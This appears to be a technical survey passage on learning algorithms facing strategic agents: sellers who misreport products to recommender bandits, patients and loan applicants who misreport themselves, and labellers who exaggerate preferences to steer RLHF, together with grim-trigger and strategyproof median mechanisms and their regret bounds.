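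*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to persuade a resident to leave before a wildfire arrives. Offline reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues chooses a style for each turn, such as empathetic or directive, and a language model writes the message. With people playing the residents, the system's average success rate across resident characters was 79%, compared with 74% for a language model without the recorded dialogues and 68% for one that looked up examples in them. In total, the system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the language model without the dialogues in 42 of 54, a difference too small to show which is better.

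When a language model played the residents, the order changed. The new system came last at 63%, behind the plain model at 81% and the one with examples at 78%. *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* proposes running experiments cheaply on language models and transferring the results to people. The reversal is a reason for caution about that proposal, although these samples were small too.

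The training data may also have the problem described in the shop example. Zhang and colleagues paired each style with the resident with whom an operator had used it. The learner's only input is the resident's recent messages. Unless those messages fully revealed how stubborn the resident was, a style paired with an easily persuaded resident would look effective regardless of its merits. Assigning styles to residents at random would have prevented this.

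## Sellers who misreport their products to a recommender

Sellers, like the customers in the shop example, have a stake in recommendations, and may give false information about their products to be recommended more often. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of restaurants that misdescribe their menus to appear higher in a delivery app's search results. The customers were new at each stage, but the same sellers come back every day, so the platform can threaten to exclude them. Most of the remedies for false product descriptions rely on this threat.

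### Why ordinary bandits fail

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, $K$ sellers compete for $T$ rounds, with one customer per round:

1. Each seller $i$ sees the true features $x^*_{t,i}$ of its product, including how well it suits the customer who has just arrived.
2. The seller reports features $x_{t,i}$. It can report any vector up to a fixed length, at no cost.
3. The platform sees only the reports and recommends one product.
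4. The platform receives the reward $\langle\theta^*,x^*_{t,i}\rangle$ plus noise, where $\theta^*$ contains the value of each feature.

Each seller wants the platform to choose it as often as possible over all rounds. There are no payments. The reward a seller promises is $\langle\theta^*,x_{t,i}\rangle$, and its true reward is $\langle\theta^*,x^*_{t,i}\rangle$.

Suppose first that the platform knows $\theta^*$ and always picks the seller with the highest promise. A seller who promises less than another won't be picked in that round, but would have at least a $1/K$ chance if it reported the best possible features. If all sellers make the same promise and it is below the maximum, any of them can make sure it is picked by promising more. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, every seller reports the best possible features in every round, and the platform picks at random.

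Suppose two sellers each have the better product for half the customers, and that the better product is worth 0.8 to the customer and the other 0.5. Choosing at random loses 0.15 per round on average, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. The regret is proportional to the number of rounds $T$, as it would be for a platform that learned nothing.

LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this kind of bandit, estimates the unknown vector $\theta^*$ by regression. It scores each product by its estimated reward plus a bonus for features it has rarely seen, then picks the product with the highest score. The sellers all report whichever features currently score highest, so their reports are again identical, and LinUCB cannot distinguish between them even if earlier lies have not distorted its estimate.

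An algorithm designed for corrupted contexts also fails. Its regret bound grows with the total amount of alteration multiplied by $\sqrt T$. If two sellers alter every report by 0.1, the total after 10,000 rounds is 2,000, which makes the bound at least 200,000. The platform can lose at most 1 per round, or 10,000 in total, so the bound gives no useful limit on its regret.

### The grim trigger

In the theory of repeated games, a player with a grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other side cheats and then never cooperates again. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to sellers. The platform cannot see whether a particular report is false, but it can compare what a seller has promised with what its products have earned. It announces that it will permanently drop any seller for which

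$$\text{total promised}\;>\;\text{total observed}+2\sqrt{n\log T},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the platform has chosen that seller. The last term is an allowance for bad luck. Among the sellers that remain, the platform picks the one with the highest promise.

With $T=10{,}000$, $\log T$ is about 9.2. Suppose a seller always promises 0.8 for a product worth 0.5. After $n$ selections, its promises exceed its rewards by $0.3n$ on average. This excess passes the allowance after about 410 selections, when it reaches 123. A seller that exaggerates by only 0.1 lasts for almost 3,700 selections, and one that exaggerates by less than 0.06 can expect to last for all 10,000.

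A seller can therefore still gain by lying. In the two-seller example, suppose one seller is always honest and the other lies only in some of the rounds where it has the worse product, promising slightly more than 0.8 to win the customer. In expectation, it can do this about 1,650 times without using up its allowance. The platform then chooses it 6,650 times instead of 5,000 and loses about 500. Over a million rounds, the lying seller could win about 17,800 customers on top of 500,000, so its gain falls from 33% to less than 4%. The gain shrinks because the allowance grows with the square root of the number of selections.

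This is the sense in which the mechanism makes sellers honest. If all sellers report truthfully, none of them can win more than roughly $\sqrt T$ extra selections by lying, and the platform's expected regret is at most $1/T$. Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the regret in every Nash equilibrium, including those in which sellers use their allowance, by a quantity of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log T}+K^2\sqrt{KT\log T}.$$

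The first term is the loss from the lies that the allowance permits. The second is the loss from rounds in which the best product belongs to a seller that the platform has already dropped. With five sellers and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 17,000, again more than the platform could lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the factor $K^2$ comes from their proof and could be removed. They also assume that the best product for a customer is better than every other by at least some fixed amount, as it is here.

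Honest reporting can be exactly optimal for sellers if rewards have no noise and the platform knows $\theta^*$. The platform then drops a seller at the first discrepancy, and in the last $K+1$ rounds it picks at random among those that remain. A seller that lies gains at most one extra selection but loses its share of the final rounds, which is worth at least $(K+1)/K$ selections. This makes the method strategyproof, a property that designers of training methods based on human preference labels also seek. With noise, a single lie in 10,000 rounds cannot be detected statistically, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no method can then achieve both exact honesty and low regret.

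### When the platform does not know what features are worth

If the platform has to learn $\theta^*$, sellers can mislead it about what features are worth. Suppose quality is the only feature and each unit adds 1 to the reward. A seller whose quality is 0.5 always reports 1. The platform sees rewards of about 0.5 and concludes that a unit is worth 0.5. If it applied this value to honest sellers, it would undervalue them all.

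But the wrong value still gives the correct forecast for the dishonest seller, since half of 1 is 0.5. The optimistic grim trigger mechanism (OptGTM) uses this. The platform runs a separate regression for each seller to learn how that seller's reports translate into rewards. It picks the seller with the highest optimistic forecast, and drops a seller if the lower bounds of its past forecasts add up to more than the observed total reward plus the usual allowance. The platform doesn't need to find $\theta^*$, because a false report does harm only if it leads to a false forecast.

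For this check, the platform has to use the forecasts it made at the time. Suppose a seller is honest for a while and then begins to exaggerate. Forecasts based on its honest period will be too high, and the gap stays in the total. If the platform recalculated all forecasts with its latest estimate, most of the gap would disappear, because regression minimizes the difference between forecasts and rewards.

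With $d$ features and honest sellers, regret is of order $d\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithms, compared with $d\sqrt T$ for the best ordinary algorithm. The extra $\sqrt K$ arises from learning about each seller separately. If the other sellers are honest, no seller can gain more than order $d\sqrt{KT}$ selections by misreporting. In every Nash equilibrium, the regret is at most of order $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$. The factor $K^2$ disappears if each seller exaggerates consistently, as in the quality example, so that some linear rule converts its reports into its true rewards.

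Real sellers may never reach an equilibrium, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated five sellers who learn by trial and error over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. The sellers began with honest reports. After each period, every seller adjusted its product's reported features in the direction that would have won it more selections. In the first period, LinUCB had lower regret than OptGTM, as expected when sellers are honest. By the last, LinUCB did almost as badly as choosing at random, while OptGTM's regret had hardly changed. The sellers facing OptGTM still altered their features but gained little by doing so. All five simulated sellers used the same simple learning rule.

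### Judging a seller by its competitors' records

Learning about each seller separately wastes information if most sellers are honest. Verma and colleagues' algorithm, COBRA, chooses products using one regression on all sellers' data. To check a seller, it predicts that seller's rewards from the other sellers' data, so no seller can influence the standard they are judged by. The idea comes from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in auction theory, which sets each bidder's payment according to the other bids. COBRA needs no payments and again relies on permanent exclusion.

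COBRA's regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ if sellers are honest, and of order $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{KT}$ in every Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium bound assumes that the optimistic forecast from everyone's data is at least as high as the reward that the reported features would actually bring. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that all their estimates become biased when several sellers exaggerate, and that they cannot prove a guarantee without such an assumption.

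The quality example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose all sellers but one have products of quality 0.5 and report 1, and the last honestly reports 0.6. The shared regression estimates that a unit of reported quality is worth about 0.5. It forecasts 0.5 for the exaggerators and 0.3 for the honest seller, so the platform stops choosing the best product. The check doesn't help, because the exaggerators' records are all consistent with one another. OptGTM would learn a separate conversion for each seller and rank the honest one highest.

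In simulations with five sellers and 1,000 customers, COBRA had lower regret than both LinUCB and OptGTM. The simulated sellers exaggerated by a random 10 to 20% regardless of what the algorithm did, so the simulations don't test whether the threat of exclusion deters sellers from exaggerating. The ranking of products also hardly changes when all sellers exaggerate by a similar percentage.

### Finding the best candidate within a budget

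Some platforms only need to make one good choice at the end, a task called best-arm identification, so regret along the way doesn't matter. In *MESHA*, Li and Zhong (2026) consider a hiring platform that can hold $T$ interviews. Each of the $K$ candidates has a fixed profile, may submit a false one before any interview, and wants to be the final choice. An interview gives a noisy score based on the true profile.

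MESHA divides the interview budget into stages. With eight candidates and 800 interviews, there are three stages. The platform first interviews each candidate 33 times, then the best four 66 times each, and then the best two 133 times each. At the end of every stage, the platform also drops candidates whose forecasts exceed their scores by too much, based only on that stage's interviews.

Giving every candidate the same number of interviews guards against manipulation, though it may look inefficient. The best methods for honest candidates give more interviews to those whose features are most informative about $\theta^*$. If one candidate's features are a mixture of two others', the method can predict her score from interviews with those two and may never interview her. Li and Zhong point out that weaker candidates can exploit this by inventing features that make the best candidate's look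 like such a mixture, which they call a starvation attack. The grim trigger does not catch the weaker candidates because they can choose features that are consistent with their own scores.

In Li and Zhong's example, however, the best candidate also reports invented features. If she had reported her real ones, they would not have been a mixture of the others', and the method would have selected her for an interview. The example proves that the attack is possible, but a candidate who knew about it could avoid it by reporting her real features.

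In simulations based on this attack, with eight candidates and three features, MESHA missed the best candidate 18.8% of the time with 60 interviews and 5.6% with 800. A leading method designed for honest candidates failed almost every time as the budget grew, with or without a grim trigger. With 64 candidates and 1,500 interviews, MESHA failed about 11 percentage points less often than OptGTM, which was not designed for this task.

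The theoretical guarantee is much weaker at this scale. In every Nash equilibrium, the probability of choosing a candidate who is worse than the best by $\zeta$ or more falls exponentially with $T$, provided that

$$\zeta\;\ge\;\frac{12\,d\,\sqrt{K\log_2 K}\,\log(1+T)}{\sqrt T}.$$

With eight candidates, three features and 800 interviews, the right side is about 42, but true scores lie between −1 and 1, so no two candidates' scores can differ by more than 2. The platform would need over a billion interviews to guarantee a choice within 0.1 of the best.

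| Method | Goal | Source of the forecasts it checks | Guarantee in every equilibrium | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptGTM, Kleine Buening and colleagues | Low regret | The seller's own record | Regret of order $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$ | Sellers do not understate their value |
| COBRA, Verma and colleagues | Low regret | The other sellers' records | Regret of order $d\sqrt T+\sqrt{KT}$ | The same, no collusion, and forecasts that stay high enough despite exaggeration |
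| MESHA, Li and Zhong | One good final choice | The candidate's own record in the current stage | Failure rate falls exponentially, for large budgets | Fixed true profiles and fully rational candidates |

Li and Zhong write that OptGTM's guarantee requires each seller's reports to match its true rewards exactly. They seem to have misread the guarantee, since its proof uses that condition only for honest sellers.

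### Users who misreport themselves

A platform can't threaten a user who comes only once. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* studies such users, for example patients who join a clinical trial and describe their medical history. The organizers publish the trial's results so far and the probability that each kind of patient gets each treatment. Patients then report whatever history gives them the best expected outcome.

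Exploration creates the conflict, because a patient wants the treatment that currently looks best, while the trial also has to try the others. Under an upper-confidence-bound rule such as LinUCB, patients can work out in advance which history leads to which treatment. Thompson sampling chooses each treatment with the probability that it is the best given current beliefs. This makes the choice random, but patients can still improve their odds of getting the treatment they want.

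Suppose the data so far favor an established treatment over a new one for all patients. The evidence is fairly strong for patients who have never been treated before, so the trial gives 90% of them the established treatment. The evidence is weaker for previously treated patients, so only 60% of them get it. Suppose a previously treated patient expects a success rate of 0.6 from the established treatment and 0.5 from the new one. Her overall expected success rate is 0.56 if she reports her history truthfully and 0.59 if she claims she has never been treated. If she lies, the trial collects too little evidence about the new treatment in her group and records what it does collect under the wrong group. If the new treatment is in fact better for people like her, the trial may never detect this. In the worst case, its regret is proportional to $T$.

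The proposed mechanism calculates the Thompson sampling probabilities and then makes the smallest adjustment that leaves no group better off claiming to be another. It finds this adjustment by solving a linear program before each patient, keeping each treatment's overall probability the same. If the two groups in the example are equally common, the only solution gives both groups the established treatment 75% of the time. Patients then have no reason to lie about their history, and the new treatment still gets tested as often as before. If the evidence later shows that the groups need different treatments, each group will prefer its own probabilities and the adjustment becomes unnecessary.

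For two groups, regret grows in proportion to $\log T$, the same order as for ordinary Thompson sampling with honest patients. Simpler methods that ignore patients' reports while exploring are also truthful, but their regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. The constant in the new bound can be large if one group is rare. If a group makes up 1% of arrivals, pooling groups makes part of the bound 100 times as large. For more than two groups, the evidence comes from simulations. Patients must also understand the published probabilities and share the beliefs used in the trial, which seems doubtful for people choosing between cancer treatments.

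### Learning only from accepted applicants

The trial records an outcome for everyone, but a bank observes outcomes only for the people it accepts. Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because one has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is rotten. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies this problem when applicants can shift their features by up to a distance $\delta$ to get accepted. The shift is pure gaming, since the bank's profit depends on the original features.

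The two problems make each other worse, because applicants alter their features to be among the people the bank learns from. The remedy relies on the pass mark, which the bank raised from 50 to 60 because applicants could add up to ten points. An applicant who scores exactly 60 may have started anywhere between 50 and 60, but one who scores 63 had no reason to add points, so 63 must be their unaltered score. The bank accepts both, but uses only applicants above the mark to estimate the relationship between features and profit. If a fixed fraction of the records in the regression were altered, the estimate would generally stay wrong no matter how many people applied.

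If applicants arrive at random and are varied enough that the bank keeps seeing all kinds of features above the mark, its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ compared with the best rule for applicants who never game. But with many features, few people lie clearly above the mark, so the constant in front of $\sqrt T$ grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. The bank can avoid this by accepting everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to game, and then fixing its rule, which gives regret of order $d\,T^{2/3}$. Harris and colleagues combine the two methods to get the smaller of the two bounds. With ten features and $\delta=0.2$, on a scale where each applicant's feature vector has length 1, the first bound becomes smaller only after about 800 billion applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, the bank would probably do better to accept everyone at first,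 if it can afford the losses.

If applicants may arrive in any order, including the worst possible one, the regret bound rises to order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. For ten features ($d = 10$) and a million applicants ($T = 10^6$), this is about 316,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. The algorithm for this case must also track a number of candidate rules that grows exponentially with $d$.

Both rates depend on applicants who stop exactly at the score they need. Harris and colleagues can allow them to overshoot by a limited amount. But if someone who needed 60 aimed for 70 to be safe, the bank would treat an altered record as an honest one. The bank also has to know $\delta$, or at least not underestimate it. An overestimate makes it reject some people it should accept.

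### Ways around the threat of exclusion

The seller mechanisms assume that nobody makes a product look worse than it is, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found that sellers can exploit them if this assumption fails. Suppose seller A's product is worth 1 to every second customer and 0 to the rest, while seller B's is always worth 0.25. If A always promises 0.5, it understates its product's value to half the customers and overstates it to the rest, and it appears to be the best choice every time. Its rewards average 0.5, so the trigger never fires, even though the platform loses 0.25 on every second customer. If customers either buy or don't buy, the platform's records look the same as if each customer had a 50% chance of wanting A's product. Checking how much rewards vary might help if the platform knew the amount of noise in advance.

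The trigger can also exclude honest sellers. If the model is right and the platform knows $\theta^*$, the chance that bad luck excludes any honest seller is at most $1/T^2$. Errors in the model are a greater risk to honest sellers. Suppose a product earns 0.1 less than its truthfully reported features imply, perhaps because the local courier is slow. The platform would treat this like an exaggeration of 0.1 and, if $T$ is 10,000, drop the seller after about 3,700 selections. Over a million rounds, an average error of less than 0.01 would be enough to exclude a seller. OptGTM can adjust for some of these errors because it learns how each seller's features translate into rewards, but COBRA compares a seller's rewards with what similar features earn for others.

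Excluding a seller also hurts the platform, which loses a product that is the best choice for some customers. If the platform excludes every seller, it earns nothing in the remaining rounds. A platform that has just caught an important seller will be tempted to make an exception, and sellers who expect an exception have less reason to be honest. The model avoids this problem by assuming the platform publicly commits to its algorithm and keeps to it.

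More obviously, an excluded seller can return under a new name. The dishonest seller with a product worth 0.5 gets about 410 selections before it has to leave. If new accounts are free, it can fill all 10,000 rounds with 25 accounts without ever being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that they can encourage truthfulness only because the platform deals with the same sellers repeatedly. They cite work on a related trick, in which sellers enter several copies of one product to be chosen more often, but they don't model re-entry after exclusion. A platform could make new accounts harder to open by checking identities or demanding a deposit, but this would also keep out some honest newcomers.

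Collusion affects the mechanisms differently. COBRA's analysis assumes that sellers don't collude, and the quality example shows why it needs this assumption. OptGTM's separate regressions prevent a group of sellers from distorting the platform's estimates of a competitor. One part of its regret bound, covering rounds in which the seller with the best product is still on the platform, holds however sellers behave. The rest depends on each seller wanting to stay. A firm that owns several accounts might sacrifice one to take customers from a rival, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because it covers only deviations by one seller at a time.

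All three mechanisms assume that sellers can't alter rewards, but real sellers buy their own products and pay for reviews. A seller that promises 0.8 when the true value is 0.5 overpromises by 1,500 over 5,000 selections. The allowance covers only about 430 of that, so the seller would need about 1,070 in fake rewards to avoid exclusion. A seller could also use fake complaints against an honest rival. If the rival has had 5,000 selections, complaints that lower its total reward by 430 would probably get it excluded. Li and Zhong leave altered rewards to future work.

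According to Li and Zhong, Braverman and colleagues began an older line of research on arms that collect the reward themselves and pass on only a share. For example, a contractor might report a smaller profit than a project made. Each arm wants to keep as much as it can over all rounds, so it understates its rewards, and the learner's regret can be proportional to the number of rounds, $T$. Later work found that common bandit algorithms resist arms that inflate their rewards, as long as the total inflation grows more slowly than $T$. A seller who can afford a fake purchase for every tenth recommendation exceeds that limit.

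### Why the threat cannot repair an old log

Sellers who learn about the trigger may report honestly from then on, but they can't change their past reports. Suppose the platform in the two-seller example has run LinUCB until now, and both sellers have always reported the best possible features. Each seller's average reward in the log is 0.65, so an analyst can correctly conclude that recommending either seller to everyone would earn 0.65. A policy that matched each customer with the right product would earn 0.8, but the reports contain no information about which product suits which customer, and more records of the same kind would not help.

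The analyst can do better if the log also includes facts that sellers could not alter, such as the customer's age or past purchases. By fitting a separate regression on these facts for each seller, the analyst may learn which customers that seller's product suits. If sellers exaggerated consistently instead of all reporting the same features, the analyst can learn how each seller's reports map to rewards, as OptGTM does.

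Such a conversion is reliable only while the seller keeps reporting as it did before. Suppose a seller with a product worth 0.3 has always reported 0.6, and the analyst learns to halve its reports. If the platform then deploys a fixed policy based on this conversion, the seller can report 1 and get a forecast of 0.5. A platform with a trigger would notice the overestimate after roughly 900 selections, but without one it would keep using the forecast for as long as the policy ran.

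The platform could also apply the trigger to the log and drop every seller that overpromised. This might remove some bad products, but it would punish sellers for lies that the old algorithm rewarded, and it would not recover the features they should have reported. The remaining sellers would have no more reason to be honest than before, unless the platform also announced that the checks would continue. It could then start a new log.

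## People who label data in order to steer a language model

The sellers in the previous section could lie about their products, but a platform could check their promises against what customers bought. When people judge a language model's answers, the developer usually has nothing to check their judgements against, because those judgements are what it wants to learn.

Developers collect these judgements, as preference labels, for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer uses many comparisons between two answers to the same prompt to estimate a reward for any answer, meaning how much people would like it, and then trains the model to give answers with high estimated rewards. In its basic form, this is an offline contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, the answer is the action, and comparisons replace the logged rewards.

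### How a labeller can exaggerate

The *Bradley-Terry model* connects labels to rewards. If an answer $y$ is worth $r(y)$ to a labeller, she prefers it to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} .$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the labeler has a 50% chance of picking either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, her chance of picking it rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. The developer can infer how strongly she prefers an answer from how consistently she picks it. Theorists usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length and friendliness, so comparisons of some answers help predict the rewards of others.

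Suppose three labellers value detailed answers at 1, 2 and 3, but each loses 2.5 to the extra reading time. A developer who averages the three values gets 2, which is less than 2.5, and trains the model to give short answers. The third labeller would have gained 0.5 from detailed ones. If she convinces the developer that she values them at 9, the mean rises to 4 and the model gives detailed answers. The other two lose 1.5 and 0.5, so the group as a whole is worse off. The median is 2 in both cases, so a developer who used it would have chosen short answers both times.

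She can do this through her labels, without stating a number. When the detailed answer has a net benefit of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will mark it as better 62% of the time. To look like someone who values detail at 9, she marks it as better practically every time. None of these labels is obviously false, since she does prefer detailed answers.

Many developers pool all labels and fit a single reward, without estimating each person's values. Pooling doesn't prevent the manipulation. If everyone is honest, detailed answers win 18%, 38% and 62% of the three labellers' comparisons, or 39% overall. If the third labeller always picks detailed answers, they win 52% overall, and a model trained to give the more popular answer switches from short answers to detailed ones.

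A labeller can also lie about something she doesn't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two labellers, which one can read as a choice between two styles of answer. Style A has 0.5 units each of accuracy and friendliness, and style B has 0.75 units of accuracy and no friendliness. The first labeller values only accuracy and the second only friendliness, each at 1 per unit. A method that maximises total welfare picks A, which is worth 1 in total, over B, which is worth 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeller, because she can pretend to be the worst off.

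A labeller who exaggerates a preference can deprive the others of almost all their reward. Suppose ten labellers each get a reward of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. Answer B also has an unusual layout, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to value this layout at slightly more than 10, a method that adds up rewards picks B, and total welfare falls from 10 to 0.01. This can happen only if the method accepts a preference from one person that is as strong as everyone else's combined. If it capped reported preferences at 1, the eleventh labeller could cancel out only one of the others, but the cap would also understate the preferences of people who really do care more than that.

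### Why a strategyproof method can perform badly

The paper that gives these examples also proves that with $k$ labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With ten labellers the limit is 10%, and collecting more labels doesn't raise it.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections in which voters rank the candidates and a rule picks one winner. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins. The argument is by contradiction:

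1. Assume that some RLHF method is strategyproof, involves no randomness and always achieves more than $1/k$ of the best welfare by some fixed margin.
2. Turn any election into a labelling problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own, and each voter becomes a labeller. A labeller gets 1 from her first choice, almost 1 from her second and almost nothing from the rest, with tiny differences that preserve her ranking.
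3. Let the RLHF method pick an answer, and declare the corresponding candidate the winner. This is a voting rule. It is strategyproof, because a voter who gained from a false ranking would correspond to a labeller who gained from false labels.
4. The rule has no dictator. Suppose one voter ranks X first and Y second, while all the others rank Y first and X last. If the first voter were a dictator, X would win and total welfare would be 1. Y would have given almost $k$, so the method would achieve only about $1/k$ of the best welfare, which step 1 excludes.
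5. At least three candidates can win. When all voters submit the same ranking, the method must pick their first or second choice, since the others are worth almost nothing. Suppose there are four candidates and only two of them could ever win. If everyone ranked the other two on top, one of those would have to win, which is a contradiction.
6. By the theorem, no voting rule has all the properties in steps 3 to 5, so no RLHF method satisfies step 1.

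Randomness doesn't help either. By a later theorem of Gibbard, a strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can only pick from one fixed pair of candidates. Suppose each of $k$ labellers has a different favourite answer, but all share the same second choice, a compromise worth almost 1 to each. Only the fixed-pair rules could pick the compromise, and if there are many possible compromises, at least one has almost no chance of being picked. When that one is everyone's second choice, the method achieves a total value of about 1, while the compromise would give almost $k$.

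The argument may fail if we restrict step 2, which allows labellers to have any ranking. Suppose answers differ only in length and everybody prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is then strategyproof. If two labellers report 1 and 2, a third can move the median to any value between 1 and 2 but no further. If her ideal is 3, reporting it honestly gives her 2, the closest available value. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) adapt an older result that under every strategyproof method, the other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes for each person, and she gets her favourite item on it.

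### The Pessimistic Median

The method proposed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the median to many features:

1. For each labeller, estimate the feature weights that make her labels most likely.
2. Around each estimate, form a set of all weights that fit her labels nearly as well.
3. Pick one weight vector from each labeller's set and take the median of each feature's weights separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
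4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the worst median in this set.

The last step applies pessimism to what people want. To avoid the impossibility result, the researchers assume that the average features of the available policies form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature's average to its maximum if the weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter.

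If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would now be the best strategy for every labeller. Suppose a labeller likes jokes and truthfully reports a positive weight on them. If the median weight on jokes is positive, she has what she wants. If it is negative, reporting a larger weight leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a negative weight cannot raise it. The same reasoning applies to each feature separately.

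Without the box assumption, a labeller can sometimes gain by misreporting her weights, even if the developer uses the median. Suppose the only options are the two styles of answer from before, and three labellers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1) on accuracy and friendliness. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, which give style A a value of 0.5 and style B a value of 0.45, so the developer picks A. The first labeller prefers B, by 0.75 to 0.7. If she reports a weight of 0 on friendliness, the median for friendliness drops to 0 and the developer picks B. The box is a strong assumption because real answers often involve this kind of trade-off. For example, a model can't easily be both brief and thorough.

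With limited labels, the method is only approximately strategyproof, and pessimism gives labellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two labellers are known to put weights of −1 and 1 on jokes, and a third has a true weight of 0.1, which the developer can estimate only to within 0.3. The worst possible median is −0.2, so the model makes no jokes. If the third labeller exaggerates her weight to 1, the worst possible median becomes 0.7 and the model makes jokes. A labeller whose true weight is above 0.3 would get jokes without exaggerating, so the most anyone can gain this way is about the size of the estimation error.

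For $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the gain from misreporting for labeller $i$ is at most of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms. If everyone is honest, welfare per labeller falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

The same limit on the loss applies if each labeller uses any strategy that is at least as good for them as every alternative, whatever the other labellers do. The results also extend from single answers to processes with several steps.

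The two bounds depend on different kinds of coverage. To measure them, let $z_\pi$ be the average features under a policy $\pi$, and let $\Sigma_i$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over labeller $i$'s comparisons, where $x$ is the difference in features between the two answers. Then

$$\kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi},$$

while $\kappa^*$ is the same square root for the best policy only, taken for the labeller whose data cover that policy worst.

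Suppose the features are detail and jokes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers differ by one unit of detail in every comparison, but by one unit of jokes in only 1% of comparisons, independently of detail. If the best policy is full detail and no jokes, then $\kappa^*=1$. The labels give little information about people's taste in jokes, but this hardly affects the developer's estimate of a policy without jokes. A labeller who misreports can try to bring about any policy, including one full of jokes, so the limit on her gain needs *uniform* coverage, meaning coverage of every policy she might bring about. Here $\kappa_i=\sqrt{1+100}\approx10$, so the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons to get the same limit on her gain from lying as it would with $\kappa_i=1$. Labellers can't make their own coverage worse, because the developer chooses which answers they compare.

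The factor $k$ in the second bound makes it weak for large groups. With 100 labellers, ten features and $\kappa^*=1$, the term is below 0.1 only if each labeller makes about ten million comparisons, ignoring constants. A thousand comparisons each would be enough to reduce the limit on lying to 0.1 when $\kappa_i=1$.

The first term, $\sqrt{d/k}$, has a more serious problem because it depends on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean as long as extreme weights are rare. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers dislike jokes with a weight of −1 and 40% like them with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so jokes would raise total welfare, but the median stays at −1 however many labellers there are. No strategyproof method could solve this by counting how strongly people feel, since everyone who likes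 jokes would report whichever positive weight has the most influence. The guarantee that the method approaches the best policy therefore holds only for populations in which the mean and the median roughly agree.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also accepts a limited incentive to lie, but it makes a different assumption about what people want. It assumes that each group of people cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. Under its proposed method, every group does best by naming its true favourite. A group may still gain by misreporting how it ranks the other answers, but this gain is bounded in equilibrium.

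### Labels that show only a direction

In the opening example, the third labeller gained by making her preference look stronger than it was. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF with pooled labels is manipulable because labellers can exaggerate in this way. In their model, the trained system gives each kind of answer in proportion to how often it wins comparisons, so if detailed answers win 39% of the comparisons, it gives a detailed answer 39% of the time. They prove that if the same mix of prompts occurs in training and in use, the system has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that draws one labeller at random for each prompt and follows her label.

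If labellers always mark the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, a label shows which answer the labeller prefers, not how strongly. The lottery then belongs to a family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues call *voting by issues*. These rules settle each choice between two answers by a vote, and an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. A labeller's total welfare is a sum over all these choices, and her vote on one choice affects only that part of the sum, so she does best by voting honestly on each.

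If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, they also express how strongly labellers prefer an answer, and anyone can gain by exaggerating. A stronger exaggeration always gains a little more, so there is no best lie. In the opening example, the system gives detailed answers 39% of the time if everyone is honest and 52% if only the third labeller exaggerates. But the other two have the same incentive, and if all three exaggerate as much as they can, the share falls to 33%, the same as if they could say only which answer they preferred. The third labeller is then worse off than if everyone had been honest, and the data no longer contain information about how much people care.

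The incentive is small when people have clear preferences, because someone who already picks her preferred answer 99% of the time can raise that rate by at most one percentage point.

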